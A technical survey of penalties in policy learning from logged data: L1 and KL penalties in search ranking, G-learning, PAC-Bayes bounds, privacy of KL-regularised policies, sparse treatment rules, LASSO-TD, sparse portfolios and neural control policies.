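The usual model for such a sequence is a Markov decision process. In state $s$ the policy takes action $a$, and the process moves to state $t$ with probability $P^a_{st}$ and gives a reward $r^a_{st}$. Neither depends on earlier states or actions. In the shop, the state is the query and the action is the search algorithm, or ranker. The reward is 1 if the customer buys something before the next query and 0 otherwise. The process ends when the customer leaves the site. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. Gupta and colleagues set it to 1, so a purchase counts the same at any point in the session.

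Let $r^a_s$ be the average reward of action $a$ in state $s$. The value $v_s$ of a state under the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$v_s = \max_a\Big[r^a_s + \gamma\sum_t P^a_{st}\,v_t\Big].$$

Value iteration solves it by starting from a guess for every $v_s$ and applying the equation until the values stop changing.

The shop doesn't know $P$ or $r$ and has to estimate them by counting. If 30 of 100 customers who searched for "headphones" then searched for "bluetooth headphones", the estimated transition probability is 0.3. The optimizer's curse then affects the maximum in the Bellman equation, and the resulting error spreads from each query to every query that can lead to it.

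Gupta and colleagues assume that the designer knows which action is usually better in each state. Call it $\xi(s)$. For the L1 penalty, they add up the probabilities of all the other actions, which avoids the problem that the full L1 norm of a policy is always 1. The objective is

$$\sum_s w^\pi_s\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r^a_s - \lambda\sum_{a\ne\xi(s)}\pi(a\mid s)\Big],$$

where $w^\pi_s$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$ under the policy. This is the same as subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of every action except the preferred one. The solution needs no new algorithm, since value iteration works on the reduced rewards. Another action replaces the preferred one only if its reward plus future value is higher by more than $\lambda$. (The threshold in the drug example was $2\lambda$ because that penalty counted each shift of probability twice.)

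For the KL penalty, the ranking goes into the reference policy. The preferred action gets probability $1-\epsilon$ and the others share $\epsilon$ equally. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence in each state, again multiplied by the expected visits, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$v_s = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r^a_s+\gamma\sum_t P^a_{st}v_t}{\beta}\Big).$$

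Value iteration also solves this problem. The policy is the tilted reference policy, with the sum of the reward and the future value, divided by $\beta$, in the exponent. The article's printed formula leaves out this division.

The article derives both objectives by seeking the most probable policy under a prior. But its "likelihood" is the exponential of the policy's value in the estimated model, which isn't the probability of the logs under any model. In McAlinn and Takanashi's terms, the result is a decision posterior. This matters in practice because the posterior doesn't include the number of records. Suppose 5% of visits lead to a purchase for both a rare query with 100 records per ranker and a common query with 10,000. The estimated difference between two rankers has a standard error of 0.031 for the rare query and 0.003 for the common one. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.02$ is less than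 one standard error for the rare query and more than six for the common one, although the rare query needs more protection against overfitting.

A prior on the transition probabilities would account for the record counts. Gupta and colleagues argue that such a prior is impractical with many states, whereas the set of actions is usually small. With the shop's 135,000 queries, the transition table for a single ranker has about 18 billion entries, though most are zero.

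### Results in simulations and on shopping logs

The first simulation has ten states, one of which ends the process, and two actions. In every state, the better action continues the process with probability 0.35 and the other with probability 0.25. The learner knows the rewards exactly but estimates the transitions from 100 samples per state, so only the transitions are noisy. If each action gets 100 samples, the estimated continuation probabilities come out in the wrong order about 6% of the time. The unpenalised policy therefore chose the worse action in some states, and both penalties improved on it.

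The gains were small. The L1 penalty can't have added more than 2%, since its chart runs from 22.8 to 23.2 in value per state. Gupta and colleagues repeated the L1 test with 20, 50, 100 and 200 samples, and the benefit shrank as the number of samples increased. Since the ranking is right everywhere in this example, a penalty strong enough to override the data entirely would give the best policy.

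The second simulation is a fairer test. It has 1,000 states, noise in the rewards as well as the transitions, and a preferred action that is best in only 82.4% of states. The noise in each sampled reward has a standard deviation of 1.5. Without a penalty, the learned policy chose the other action in more than 30% of states, when the right share was 17.6%. As either penalty grew stronger, the true value rose and then fell, because the policy began to choose the preferred action where it was worse. (The printed reward distributions favour the other action, which would pay more at once in about 84% of states, so the article has probably swapped the two labels.)

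Neither simulation shows one penalty doing better than the other under either kind of noise. The article plots the two penalties in separate charts and doesn't compare them at matched strengths. It keeps the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.25$ and varies only the reference probability of the other action.

In the real logs, the shop had used ranker 1 in one period and ranker 2, which was known to be better on average, in a later one. Gupta and colleagues estimated a decision process from these periods, learned policies from it, and scored them on a second process estimated from other periods. The two estimates differed noticeably, with a total variation of 0.08 between their transition probabilities for a typical query.

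The best L1 policy, at $\lambda = 0.02$, scored about 0.7% higher than always using ranker 2. The best KL policy scored 0.69% higher, with $\beta = 0.001$ and a reference probability of $10^{-8}$ for ranker 1. These figures are probably too high, since the researchers chose the strengths by their scores on the same evaluation data. They then kept the strengths fixed and repeated the test with ranker 2 and a newer ranker 3:

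| Policy | Counts later purchases in the session | Change from always using ranker 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | −0.1% |
| L1 penalty | Yes | +0.214% |
| KL penalty | Yes | +0.207% |
| No penalty | No | −6.33% |
| Fixed threshold for leaving ranker 3 | No | −2.92% |

The penalties turned a small loss into a small gain. Among the policies that had a threshold or penalty, taking account of later queries made a much larger difference, about 3 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues give "mens gifts" as an example of a query that the older ranker handled better over a whole session. Customers who typed it searched several more times, and a policy that counts only immediate purchases misses what happened later.

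The near tie between the penalties is a consequence of the chosen settings. Let $x$ be the probability of using ranker 1 for some query. At $\beta = 0.001$ and a reference probability of $10^{-8}$, the KL penalty is

$$0.001\,\big[x\log x + (1-x)\log(1-x)\big] + 0.0184\,x,$$

up to a negligible term. The part in brackets is never larger than 0.7 in size, so the penalty is within 0.0007 of an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.0184$. If ranker 1 looks better by 0.015, the L1 policy at $\lambda = 0.02$ never uses it and the KL policy uses it 3% of the time. If it looks better by 0.025, the L1 policy always uses it and the KL policy does so 99.9% of the time. The experiment in effect ran the same penalty twice.

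The table has no error bars, so a gain of 0.2% could be noise. The rankers also ran in different periods, and a change in the season or the stock would look like a difference between rankers. The scores came from a model of the shop's customers rather than a live trial. Because the logs covered both actions well and the ranking was right on average, the study doesn't test either penalty with poor coverage or a wrong ranking.

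### Relaxing the penalty as data accumulate

A constant penalty makes the policy worse once the data are good enough. Even with unlimited logs, the L1 policy would use the preferred ranker wherever that ranker was worse by less than $\lambda$. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) proposes G-learning, which starts with a strong KL penalty and weakens it as the learner gathers experience.

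G-learning modifies Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action in each state and needs no model of the transitions. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate partway towards the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate in the next state $s'$. That highest estimate is too high on average, and later updates have to correct the error.

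Fox and colleagues point out that the bias harms the policy most when the gap between two actions' values is about as large as the noise. Noise is unlikely to hide a much larger gap, and choosing the wrong action loses little value when the gap is much smaller. But this reasoning applies only within a single state, because a clearly worse action can still look best if it leads to states whose values are all overestimated.

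G-learning replaces the maximum with a softer average:

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,G(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma\,\beta\log\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid s')\,e^{G(s',a')/\beta}\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which falls as the learner revisits the same state and action. The original uses costs instead of rewards, and its $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty strength, which is $\beta$ here. Suppose three actions in the next state are all worth 0, but their estimates are 1, 0 and −1, and the reference policy is uniform. Q-learning would value that state at 1, while G-learning would value it at 0.03 with $\beta = 10$, 0.31 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.89 with $\beta = 0.1$.

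If the three estimates were correct, the true value would be 1 and the softer average would be too low. As the penalty goes from very strong to very weak, the result changes continuously from the average under the reference policy, which can't exceed the value of the best action, to the maximum estimate, which is too high on average. Some strength in between therefore removes the bias at each step, but this argument doesn't show how to find it.

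In practice, Fox and colleagues use the schedule

$$\beta_t = \frac{1}{kt}$$

after $t$ updates, with a constant $k$. The variance of an average also falls as $1/t$, so the penalty weakens at the same rate as the noise, as it did for the Laplace prior. They chose $k$ by making five preliminary runs with different values and keeping the one whose policy had the lowest cost.

The experiments use an 8 by 8 grid with walls and a goal. The learner can move in eight directions or stay still, and a random slide may follow each move. In the first version, every step costs exactly 1. In the second, the cost has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. In the third, each action's mean cost is drawn from between 1 and 3, and the standard deviation is 4. The best values of $k$ for the three versions were $10^{-3}$, $10^{-4}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$, so the noisier problems needed a slower schedule. After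 250,000 updates, the penalty strength was 0.004, 0.04 and 0.08 respectively.

In both noisy versions, G-learning beat Q-learning and four other methods on all three measures, averaged over 100 runs: the bias of the values, their absolute error and the extra cost of the learned policy. One of the other methods always averaged over the reference policy, which amounts to an infinitely strong penalty. It beat Q-learning early on in every version but fell behind later, so a penalty that never relaxes can look good in a short experiment.

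The experiments used a uniform reference policy, which encodes no prior knowledge about the actions. Fox and colleagues recommend a reference that encodes everything the designer knows and nothing more. If moving into a wall is usually but not always a mistake, the reference can give that move a low probability without forbidding it. They warn that a wrong reference can slow learning.

Unlike learning from a fixed log, G-learning also receives new data at every update. Repeated passes over the same records increase $t$ without reducing the noise, so weakening the penalty on that schedule would bring the bias back. For logged decisions, the penalty's strength should depend on the number of records, not the number of training steps.

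### Guarantees that depend on the KL divergence

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds give another reason to use a KL penalty when learning from logged decisions. With high probability, such a bound limits the gap between estimated and true value for every policy at once. The limit grows with a policy's KL divergence from a reference policy.

The last condition is essential because a bound for a single policy fixed in advance doesn't protect a learner who searches through many policies using one dataset, as Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*. The optimizer's curse applies to that search too.

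A simple bound of this kind dates from 2011, and Gouverneur, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits*, give a short proof. It applies to single decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and to estimates from inverse propensity weighting. Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy, $\hat V(\pi)$ its estimate from $n$ records, and $p_{\min}$ the lowest probability that the logging policy gave to any action. The logging policy is the one that made the recorded decisions. For any $\beta$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

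$$|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)| \le \beta\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\frac{2}{\delta}\Big)+\frac{1}{8\beta n\,p_{\min}^2}.$$

Only the KL term depends on the policy, so the policy with the highest guaranteed value maximises the estimated value minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. This is the usual KL-penalised objective.

Suppose the logging policy chose each of ten actions equally often in 10,000 records, so that $p_{\min} = 0.1$, and the reference policy is also uniform. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.015$, the bound is 0.14 for the reference policy and 0.17 for a policy that always takes one action. If each action's reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the highest of the ten estimated rewards is too high by only about 0.03 on average. The bound is much larger because it has to hold for 95% of datasets, whatever the rewards are.

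Poor coverage quickly makes the bound useless. If the rarest action had a logging probability of 0.01, the limit at the same KL divergence would be 1.7 even with the best choice of $\beta$, although the maximum reward is 1. Restoring the original guarantee would require a hundred times as many records.

The designer has to choose $\beta$ before seeing the data, although the best value depends on how far the learned policy ends up from the reference. Gouverneur and colleagues derive a second bound that avoids this choice:

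$$|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)| \le \frac{1}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\big(4\cdot 3.14/(3\delta)\big)}{n}}.$$

In the same example it gives 0.21 for the reference policy and 0.26 for the policy that always takes one action.

A bound that works in both directions also limits what the penalty can cost. Let $f(\pi)$ be the bound, $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises $\hat V - f$, and $\pi^\dagger$ the truly best policy. Then

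$$V(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat V(\hat\pi)-f(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat V(\pi^\dagger)-f(\pi^\dagger)\ \ge\ V(\pi^\dagger)-2f(\pi^\dagger).$$

The learned policy is worse than the best one by at most twice the bound at the best policy, or about 0.35 in the example with $\beta = 0.015$. Aouali and colleagues note that the estimates need to be accurate only for the best policy. The gap is therefore smaller when the reference is already close to the best policy.

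Older bounds use a measure of how rich the whole set of policies is. That measure is the same for every policy in the set, so it doesn't affect which one the learner chooses. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains that the KL term can give tighter bounds because it depends on the reference and the learned policy. The bounds are tighter only if the reference is good.

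The proofs require a reference that doesn't depend on the records used to compute the bound. Otherwise, the designer could set the reference to the learned policy and make the KL term zero. The logging policy qualifies because it existed before the records did, but strictly speaking, a copy of it fitted to those records does not. According to *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025), the reference may depend on earlier data, so a designer can fit it to one part of the log and apply the bound to the rest.

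*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) shows that a guarantee of this type can be useful with realistic amounts of data. Inverse propensity weighting gives a success the weight $1/p$ if the logging policy took that action with probability $p$, so a few rare successes can dominate an estimate. The paper's method discounts rare actions, even if the reference policy doesn't, by replacing the weight with $\log(1+c/p)/c$ for a small constant $c$. At $c = 0.01$, a success with a logging probability of 0.01 counts as 69 instead of 100, and one with a logging probability of 0.001 counts as 240 instead of 1,000.

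The bound then adds a KL penalty of strength $1/(cn)$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 records. This penalty uses the KL divergence between distributions over the policy's parameters instead of its actions. That divergence is at least as large as the one between the resulting action probabilities, and can be much larger, so the same strength penalises the policy more.

They tested the method on four image datasets converted to logged decisions. The policy predicts an image's label, and the log records only whether that prediction earned a reward. The logs had between 57,000 and 153,700 records. On average over 200 scenarios, the learned policy was guaranteed to close 26% of the gap between the logging policy and a perfect one, and it actually closed 37%. The method needed no separate data to tune the penalty.

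In another experiment, the task was to choose among four given policies, including the logging policy. Selecting by the ordinary inverse propensity estimate gave a policy worse than the logging policy in 11 of 110 trials. Selecting by the smoothed estimate never did, and it gave the best policy in 86 trials, compared with 75 for the ordinary estimate. This experiment had no KL term, so it supports pessimism about rare actions rather than the KL penalty in particular.

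None of these bounds covers the shopping sessions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three things that make sequences harder: steps within a session are correlated, a new policy changes which states come up, and estimates of total reward can vary widely.

### How much a single record can matter

Under a KL penalty, no single record can change the policy much. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this as a differential privacy guarantee in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*. A procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, so when $\varepsilon$ is small, the result reveals little about any one person's data.

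Suppose one record can change each estimated reward by at most $\Delta$. In the tilted policy, that changes the exponential $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ and the normalising constant $Z$ by at most a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ each. Sampling one action from this policy is therefore private with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2\Delta}{\beta},$$

whatever the reference policy is. Without a penalty, no finite $\varepsilon$ would do, because one record could reverse the order of two close estimates and move an action's probability from 0 to 1. The same can happen at the threshold of the L1 penalty that Gupta and colleagues used.

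If the estimated rewards are simple averages and every action has at least $N$ records with rewards between 0 and $R$, the result of Zhang and colleagues becomes

$$\varepsilon = \frac{4R}{\beta(N-1)}.$$

With $R = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and 401 records per action, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so one record changes an action's probability by at most about 11%. At $\beta = 0.001$, the strength used in the shopping test, the same guarantee for a single decision would require 40,001 records per action. If some actions have few records, the theorem gives a weaker guarantee, provided the learner also lowers its estimates for those actions.

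The guarantee covers one sampled action and doesn't extend to publishing the policy itself. For $T$ samples the privacy loss can add up to $T\varepsilon$, so a hundred samples at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ could give a total of 10, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 22,000. Zhang and colleagues extend the result to RLHF, but they assume that the reward is a linear function of known features and that training comes close to the optimal policy. The work is purely theoretical.

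Limiting each record's influence helps against sampling noise but does little against an error that many records share, such as one caused by a seasonal rise in sales while one ranker was running.

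## Putting an L1 penalty on a policy's weights or inputs

The shop in the previous section learned a separate choice for each search query. A hospital can't do this for each patient, because no two patients are alike. It needs a formula that turns age, test results and medical history into a treatment, and a formula with fifty inputs can fit a lot of noise. An L1 penalty on the formula's weights acts as a prior that few inputs should affect the decision. The shop's L1 penalty was instead a prior that one action is usually best.

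### Patient characteristics in treatment rules

A linear treatment rule scores each treatment with a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics and picks the treatment with the highest score. *Variable selection for estimating optimal treatment regimes with multiple treatments* (Fang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of useful characteristic. A prognostic characteristic predicts how well the patient will do under any treatment, while a prescriptive one changes which treatment is best. Only prescriptive characteristics belong in the rule, and an L1 penalty on the rule's weights amounts to a prior belief that few characteristics are prescriptive.

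If an L1 penalty removes every characteristic, all patients get the same treatment. The penalty therefore pulls the rule towards one treatment for everyone, which can be far from the reference policy used in a KL penalty.

The method of Fang and Liu begins by estimating, for each patient $i$ and treatment $k$, the gain $\hat w_{ik}$ over the worst treatment for that patient. The estimates combine a model of outcomes with a model of how doctors assigned treatments, and they are reliable in large samples if either model is right. The method then minimises

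$$-\frac{1}{n(K+1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\hat w_{ik}\log P_k(x_i) + \lambda\sum_{k}\lVert\eta_k\rVert_1.$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients and $K+1$ is the number of treatments. $P_k(x)$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_k\cdot x}$, where $x$ contains the patient's characteristics and $\eta_k$ contains the weights for treatment $k$. The first term rewards the rule for giving high probability to treatments with large estimated gains. Standard software for penalised regression can solve the problem.

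One treatment serves as the baseline, with all its weights fixed at zero, and the choice of baseline affects the penalty. In one of the simulations, the true weights on the first three characteristics are (0, 0, 0) for the baseline, (1, −1, 0) for the second treatment and (1, −1, 1) for the third. Their L1 norms add up to 5. If the second treatment were the baseline, the same rule would have weights of (−1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the total would be 3. The penalty as written therefore favours rules in which the other treatments differ from the baseline in few ways.

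Fang and Liu simulated trials with three or four treatments and 10 or 50 characteristics, of which three or four were prescriptive. In a typical case with three treatments and 500 patients, the penalty cut the share of patients given the wrong treatment from 10.6% to 8.7% with 10 characteristics, and from 21.6% to 9.5% with 50. Adding 40 useless characteristics therefore raised the penalised rule's error only slightly. The rule always kept the three prescriptive characteristics, but it also kept about three useless ones, even when the number of patients was doubled. In the hardest case, with four treatments, the error fell only from 47.3% to 36.7%. All the simulations suit an L1 penalty, since few characteristics matter and none are correlated.

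They also applied the method to a trial that treated 577 patients for chronic depression with psychotherapy, the drug nefazodone, or both. The data included 50 patient characteristics. The rule assigned the combination to 389 patients without a penalty and 461 with it, so the penalty moved the rule closer to giving everyone the same treatment. The estimated average depression score at the end (lower is better) was 8.17 with the penalty, 8.83 without it, and 9.90 if everyone got the combination. The difference of 0.66 between the two learned rules is smaller than the standard error of either. Fang and Liu describe no separate test patients, so the optimizer's curse may explain part of the advantage over giving everyone the combination.

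Many patients need a series of decisions. Most methods learn the last decision first and work backwards, with a separate penalty at each stage, so a mistake at a later stage carries over to the earlier ones. Liu, Wang and Zeng (2025), in *Simultaneous Feature Selection for Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens*, learn all the stages at once. Their starting point is the inverse propensity estimate of a rule's value, which here counts only patients whose actual treatments matched the rule at every stage. An all-or-nothing match is hard to optimise, so they replace it with a ramp. If the outcomes $Y_i$ are never negative, they maximise

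$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{Y_i\,\min_t \psi(m_{it})}{\prod_t p_{it}} \;-\; \lambda\sum_j\frac{\sum_t|\beta_{tj}|}{\sqrt{\sum_t\tilde\beta_{tj}^2}}.$$

The margin $m_{it}$ is positive when patient $i$'s treatment at stage $t$ agreed with the rule, and $p_{it}$ is the probability of that treatment. The ramp $\psi$ is 0 for negative margins, rises linearly to 1 at a margin of 1, and stays there for larger margins. A second tuning constant, omitted here, sets the ramp's steepness.

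The penalty multiplies the absolute value of each weight $\beta_{tj}$, for characteristic $j$ at stage $t$, by a factor that is smaller when the characteristic's preliminary weights $\tilde\beta$ are larger. This factor is $\lambda$ for a characteristic with preliminary weights of 0.6 and 0.8 at the two stages, and $20\lambda$ for one with 0.03 and 0.04. A large preliminary weight at one stage therefore lowers the penalty on the same characteristic at the other. This encodes a belief that a characteristic is likely to matter at several stages or at none, and it shrinks large effects less than a constant L1 penalty does.

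Liu, Wang and Zeng simulated two-stage treatment with 15 candidate characteristics, five of which mattered. Over 500 repetitions, they compared their method with four others that select characteristics one stage at a time. When a linear model was nearly right, the best competitor, A-learning, did slightly better, with an average reward of 9.5 against 9.4 for 400 patients. When the outcomes depended on squares of the characteristics, the new method did better, averaging 24.2 against A-learning's 21.1. The other three methods were far behind in both settings. With the linear model, the share of characteristics that the new method wrongly kept or dropped at the first stage fell from 10% with 200 patients to 5% with 400. The article calls this share the false discovery rate, which normally means the share of selected characteristics that are false. No version ran without a penalty, so we can't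 tell how much of the benefit came from the L1 term and how much from learning the stages together.

The test on real data used the records of 335 patients with type 2 diabetes, split at random into training and test halves 500 times. The new method had the largest estimated reduction in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, at 0.215 percentage points a year. But a competing method that used almost no patient characteristics at the second stage reached 0.207. The new method also had an unfair advantage, because its preliminary weights came from all the patients, including those in the test half.

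### Features of a value function

Many policies have no weights of their own because the learner estimates the value of each action from a set of features and chooses the action with the highest estimate. The L1 penalty then has to act on the value estimate. This amounts to a prior that few features predict future reward, which is only loosely related to how many features affect the decision. A prognostic feature, which raises the value of every action equally, does not affect the choice. The penalty may still keep it because it predicts well, and drop a weaker feature that would have changed the choice.

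The best-known method of this kind is LASSO-TD, which dates from 2009. It estimates the value of a state $s$ as $\theta\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the state's features and $\theta$ their weights. From $n$ records of a state $s_i$, a reward $r_i$ and a next state $s'_i$, it looks for weights that satisfy

$$\theta = \arg\min_u\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\big(r_i+\gamma\,\theta\cdot\phi(s'_i)-u\cdot\phi(s_i)\big)^2+\lambda\lVert u\rVert_1.$$

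This resembles the lasso, except that the target of the regression contains $\theta$, the weights that the regression estimates. The method therefore solves an equation instead of minimising a single objective, and the equation may have several solutions. *A Dantzig Selector Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (Geist, Scherrer and colleagues, 2012) explains that a unique solution requires a condition on the data that can fail when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated.

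Their example has two states. State 1 gives a reward of 0 and state 2 gives −1, and both lead to state 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values are −9 and −10. The only feature equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. If the data contain both states equally often, the condition fails for any discount factor above 5/6. At 0.9 and $\lambda = 1.5$, the weights −2.5, 0 and 12.5 all solve the equation, and the last predicts values of +12.5 and +25. For $\lambda$ below 1, the only solution is a weight of $5(1+\lambda)$, so a stronger penalty makes the weight larger.

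Geist and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the weights with the smallest L1 norm among those that satisfy the unpenalised equations to within $\lambda$. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. In the example it gives a single answer, $5(1-\lambda)$ for $\lambda$ below 1 and 0 above that. The answer still has the wrong sign because the data overrepresent a state that the process leaves at once, and changing the penalty does not correct for this poor coverage.

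The L1 methods do well when most features are useless. Geist and colleagues tested them on a chain of 20 states with 400 recorded steps and 800 features of pure noise. The average prediction error was 0.26 for LASSO-TD and 2.82 for an L2 penalty, which penalizes the sum of squared weights. Both figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could find only because they knew the true values. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't apply because the recorded data don't include the true value of any state. The advantage of L1 over L2 shrank as the data became less like what the policy under evaluation would produce.

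An L1 penalty also shrinks the features that matter. Suzuki and Slavakis (2025), in *Nonconvex Regularization for Feature Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, replace $|\theta|$ with a penalty that levels off. Its basic form is

$$\psi_\tau(\theta)=\begin{cases}|\theta|-\theta^2/(2\tau) & \text{if } |\theta|\le\tau,\\ \tau/2 & \text{if } |\theta|>\tau.\end{cases}$$

This penalty acts like an L1 penalty near zero but stops growing once a weight's magnitude exceeds $\tau$, so the corresponding Bayesian prior is flat for large weights. At $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1.5$, it turns the estimates 0.3, −1.1 and 2.0 into 0, −0.9 and 2.0, whereas L1 gives 0, −0.6 and 1.5.

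The levelling off can create false minima when there are more features than records. Suzuki and Slavakis therefore apply it only to combinations of features that vary enough in the data, and keep a plain L1 penalty on the rest. On the same kind of 20-state chain, with 1,000 irrelevant features and every method tuned for its best result, their method estimated values much more accurately than two L1 methods did. This evidence comes from one small problem. The method also has the same circular target as LASSO-TD, so its convergence proof must assume that a solution exists.

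### Portfolio weights

An investment portfolio is a simple policy whose weights are the decision. Each weight is the fraction of the money in one asset, and the weights sum to 1. A negative weight is a short position, in which the investor sells a borrowed asset and gains if its price falls. Harry Markowitz's classic method picks the weights that give the lowest variance in returns for a given average return. It relies on estimates of average returns and correlations, and small errors in these can change the weights a lot.

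Brodie, Daubechies and colleagues (2008), in *Sparse and stable Markowitz portfolios*, add an L1 penalty to the variance. Because the weights $w_i$ sum to 1,

$$\sum_i|w_i| = 1+2\sum_{w_i<0}|w_i|.$$

Because portfolio weights sum to one, L1 regularization penalizes only short positions. The penalty acts as a prior that large short positions mostly reflect estimation errors. Once $\lambda$ is large enough, the best portfolio has no short positions, and raising $\lambda$ further changes nothing. An L1 penalty on action probabilities has no effect at any strength, because they also sum to one and are never negative.

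Brodie and colleagues built portfolios every June from 1976 to 2005, using the previous five years of monthly returns, and held each for a year. The assets were 48 industry portfolios in one test and 100 portfolios grouped by company size and book value in another. The benchmark put equal amounts into every asset, a strategy that none of several optimisation methods consistently beat in an earlier survey. The table gives the Sharpe ratio, which is the average monthly return divided by its standard deviation, over all 30 years. Portfolios with more assets generally correspond to weaker penalties.

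| Assets held, of 48 | Sharpe ratio | Assets held, of 100 | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–11 (no short positions) | 41% | 3–13 (no short positions) | 30% |
| 8–16 | 40% | 11–20 | 33% |
| 17–24 | 34% | 21–30 | 39% |
| 25–32 | 28% | 31–40 | 40% |
| 33–40 | 26% | 41–50 | 39% |
| 41–48 | 22% | 51–60 | 34% |
| 48 (equal weights) | 27% | 100 (equal weights) | 28% |

With 48 assets, the strongest penalty was best and the weakest did worse than equal weights. The portfolio without short positions had the same average return as equal weights, so its whole advantage came from lower variance. With 100 assets, some short positions helped, and the strongest penalty barely beat equal weights. From 1976 to 1981 it did much worse than them, by 21% to 38%. An investor in 1976 could not have known which row to choose, so the best figure in each column overstates what the method would have earned.

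### Neural control policies

An L1 penalty on the weights of a neural network control policy expresses a general belief that a simpler network will cope better with situations not seen in training. It can't express a designer's beliefs about individual weights, because a single weight has no meaning on its own. Gradient descent also seldom sets weights to exactly zero, so the penalty mostly shrinks them without removing any inputs.

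Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, tested such penalties on nine simulated robot tasks, including making a humanoid walk and stand up. They trained with four algorithms, giving 36 combinations of task and algorithm, and ran each setting five times. They said a penalty "improved" a combination if its average result minus one standard deviation beat the average without a penalty and passed a minimum score. They said it "hurt" if its average plus one standard deviation fell below the average without a penalty.

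| Penalty on the policy network | Improved | Improved, three easy tasks | Improved, six hard tasks | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 44.4% | 16.7% | 58.3% | 2.8% |
| L2 | 52.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% | 0% |

The 2.8% represents a single combination, and L2 leads L1 by three combinations. The researchers tried four strengths for each combination and kept the best, which makes both penalties look better than they are. If a penalty had no effect and the results varied normally between runs, the best of four strengths would still count as an improvement roughly one time in five. L1 improved results no more often than that on the easy tasks, but did so much more often on the hard ones. The low rate of harm also depends on tuning the strength, so someone who picks $\lambda$ without tuning could do worse.

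The gains held when Liu, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on five tasks with five other settings of the learning rate and similar hyperparameters. Both penalties again scored well above no penalty on average. In one of the largest effects, an L2 penalty raised the average return on a humanoid task from 3,485 to 8,148 and cut the size of the policy's weights by more than two thirds.

These algorithms also train a second network to estimate values, so the penalty can apply to either network or both. On six of the tasks, L1 improved 45.8% of combinations when applied to the policy network alone, 12.5% when applied to the value network alone and 41.7% when applied to both. For L2 the figures were 58.3%, 16.7% and 37.5%. The researchers did not establish why penalizing the value network helps less. One plausible reason is that shrinking a value model can mislead the policy, as in the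 ridge regression example by Bastani and colleagues.

### Actions with zero probability

A policy can also be sparse in its actions. An entropy bonus, which is a KL penalty with a uniform reference, never gives an action zero probability, but some related penalties do. The simplest uses squared probabilities:

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_a\pi(a)^2.$$

The sum of squares is smallest when all the actions are equally likely, so this penalty also spreads out the probability. Up to a constant, it is a version of what physicists call Tsallis entropy. The best policy is

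$$\pi(a)=\max\!\Big(\frac{r(a)-\nu}{\beta},\,0\Big),$$

where $\nu$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier drug example, the estimated rewards were 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0. At $\beta = 1$, $\nu$ is 1.1 and the probabilities are 0, 0.1 and 0.9. An ordinary entropy bonus of the same strength gives 0.20, 0.25 and 0.55.

Under ordinary entropy, the bonus per unit of probability grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero, so every action keeps some probability. Under the squared penalty, that bonus is zero at zero probability, so the optimal policy leaves out any action whose reward is below $\nu$.

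Sparsity in the action probabilities is unrelated to sparsity in the weights. A treatment rule with only two nonzero weights may give every drug some probability, and one that uses all fifty characteristics may exclude most drugs. If a policy never takes an action, its logs contain no records of that action, and the inverse propensity estimates behind both treatment methods above require every treatment to have some chance of appearing in the data. A designer who plans to learn from the policy's own logs should therefore give every acceptable action a nonzero probability.

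### Sparse updates in language models

Reinforcement learning leaves most of a language model's parameters unchanged, even without an L1 penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters stayed the same, with 86.0% unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Supervised training on example answers left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

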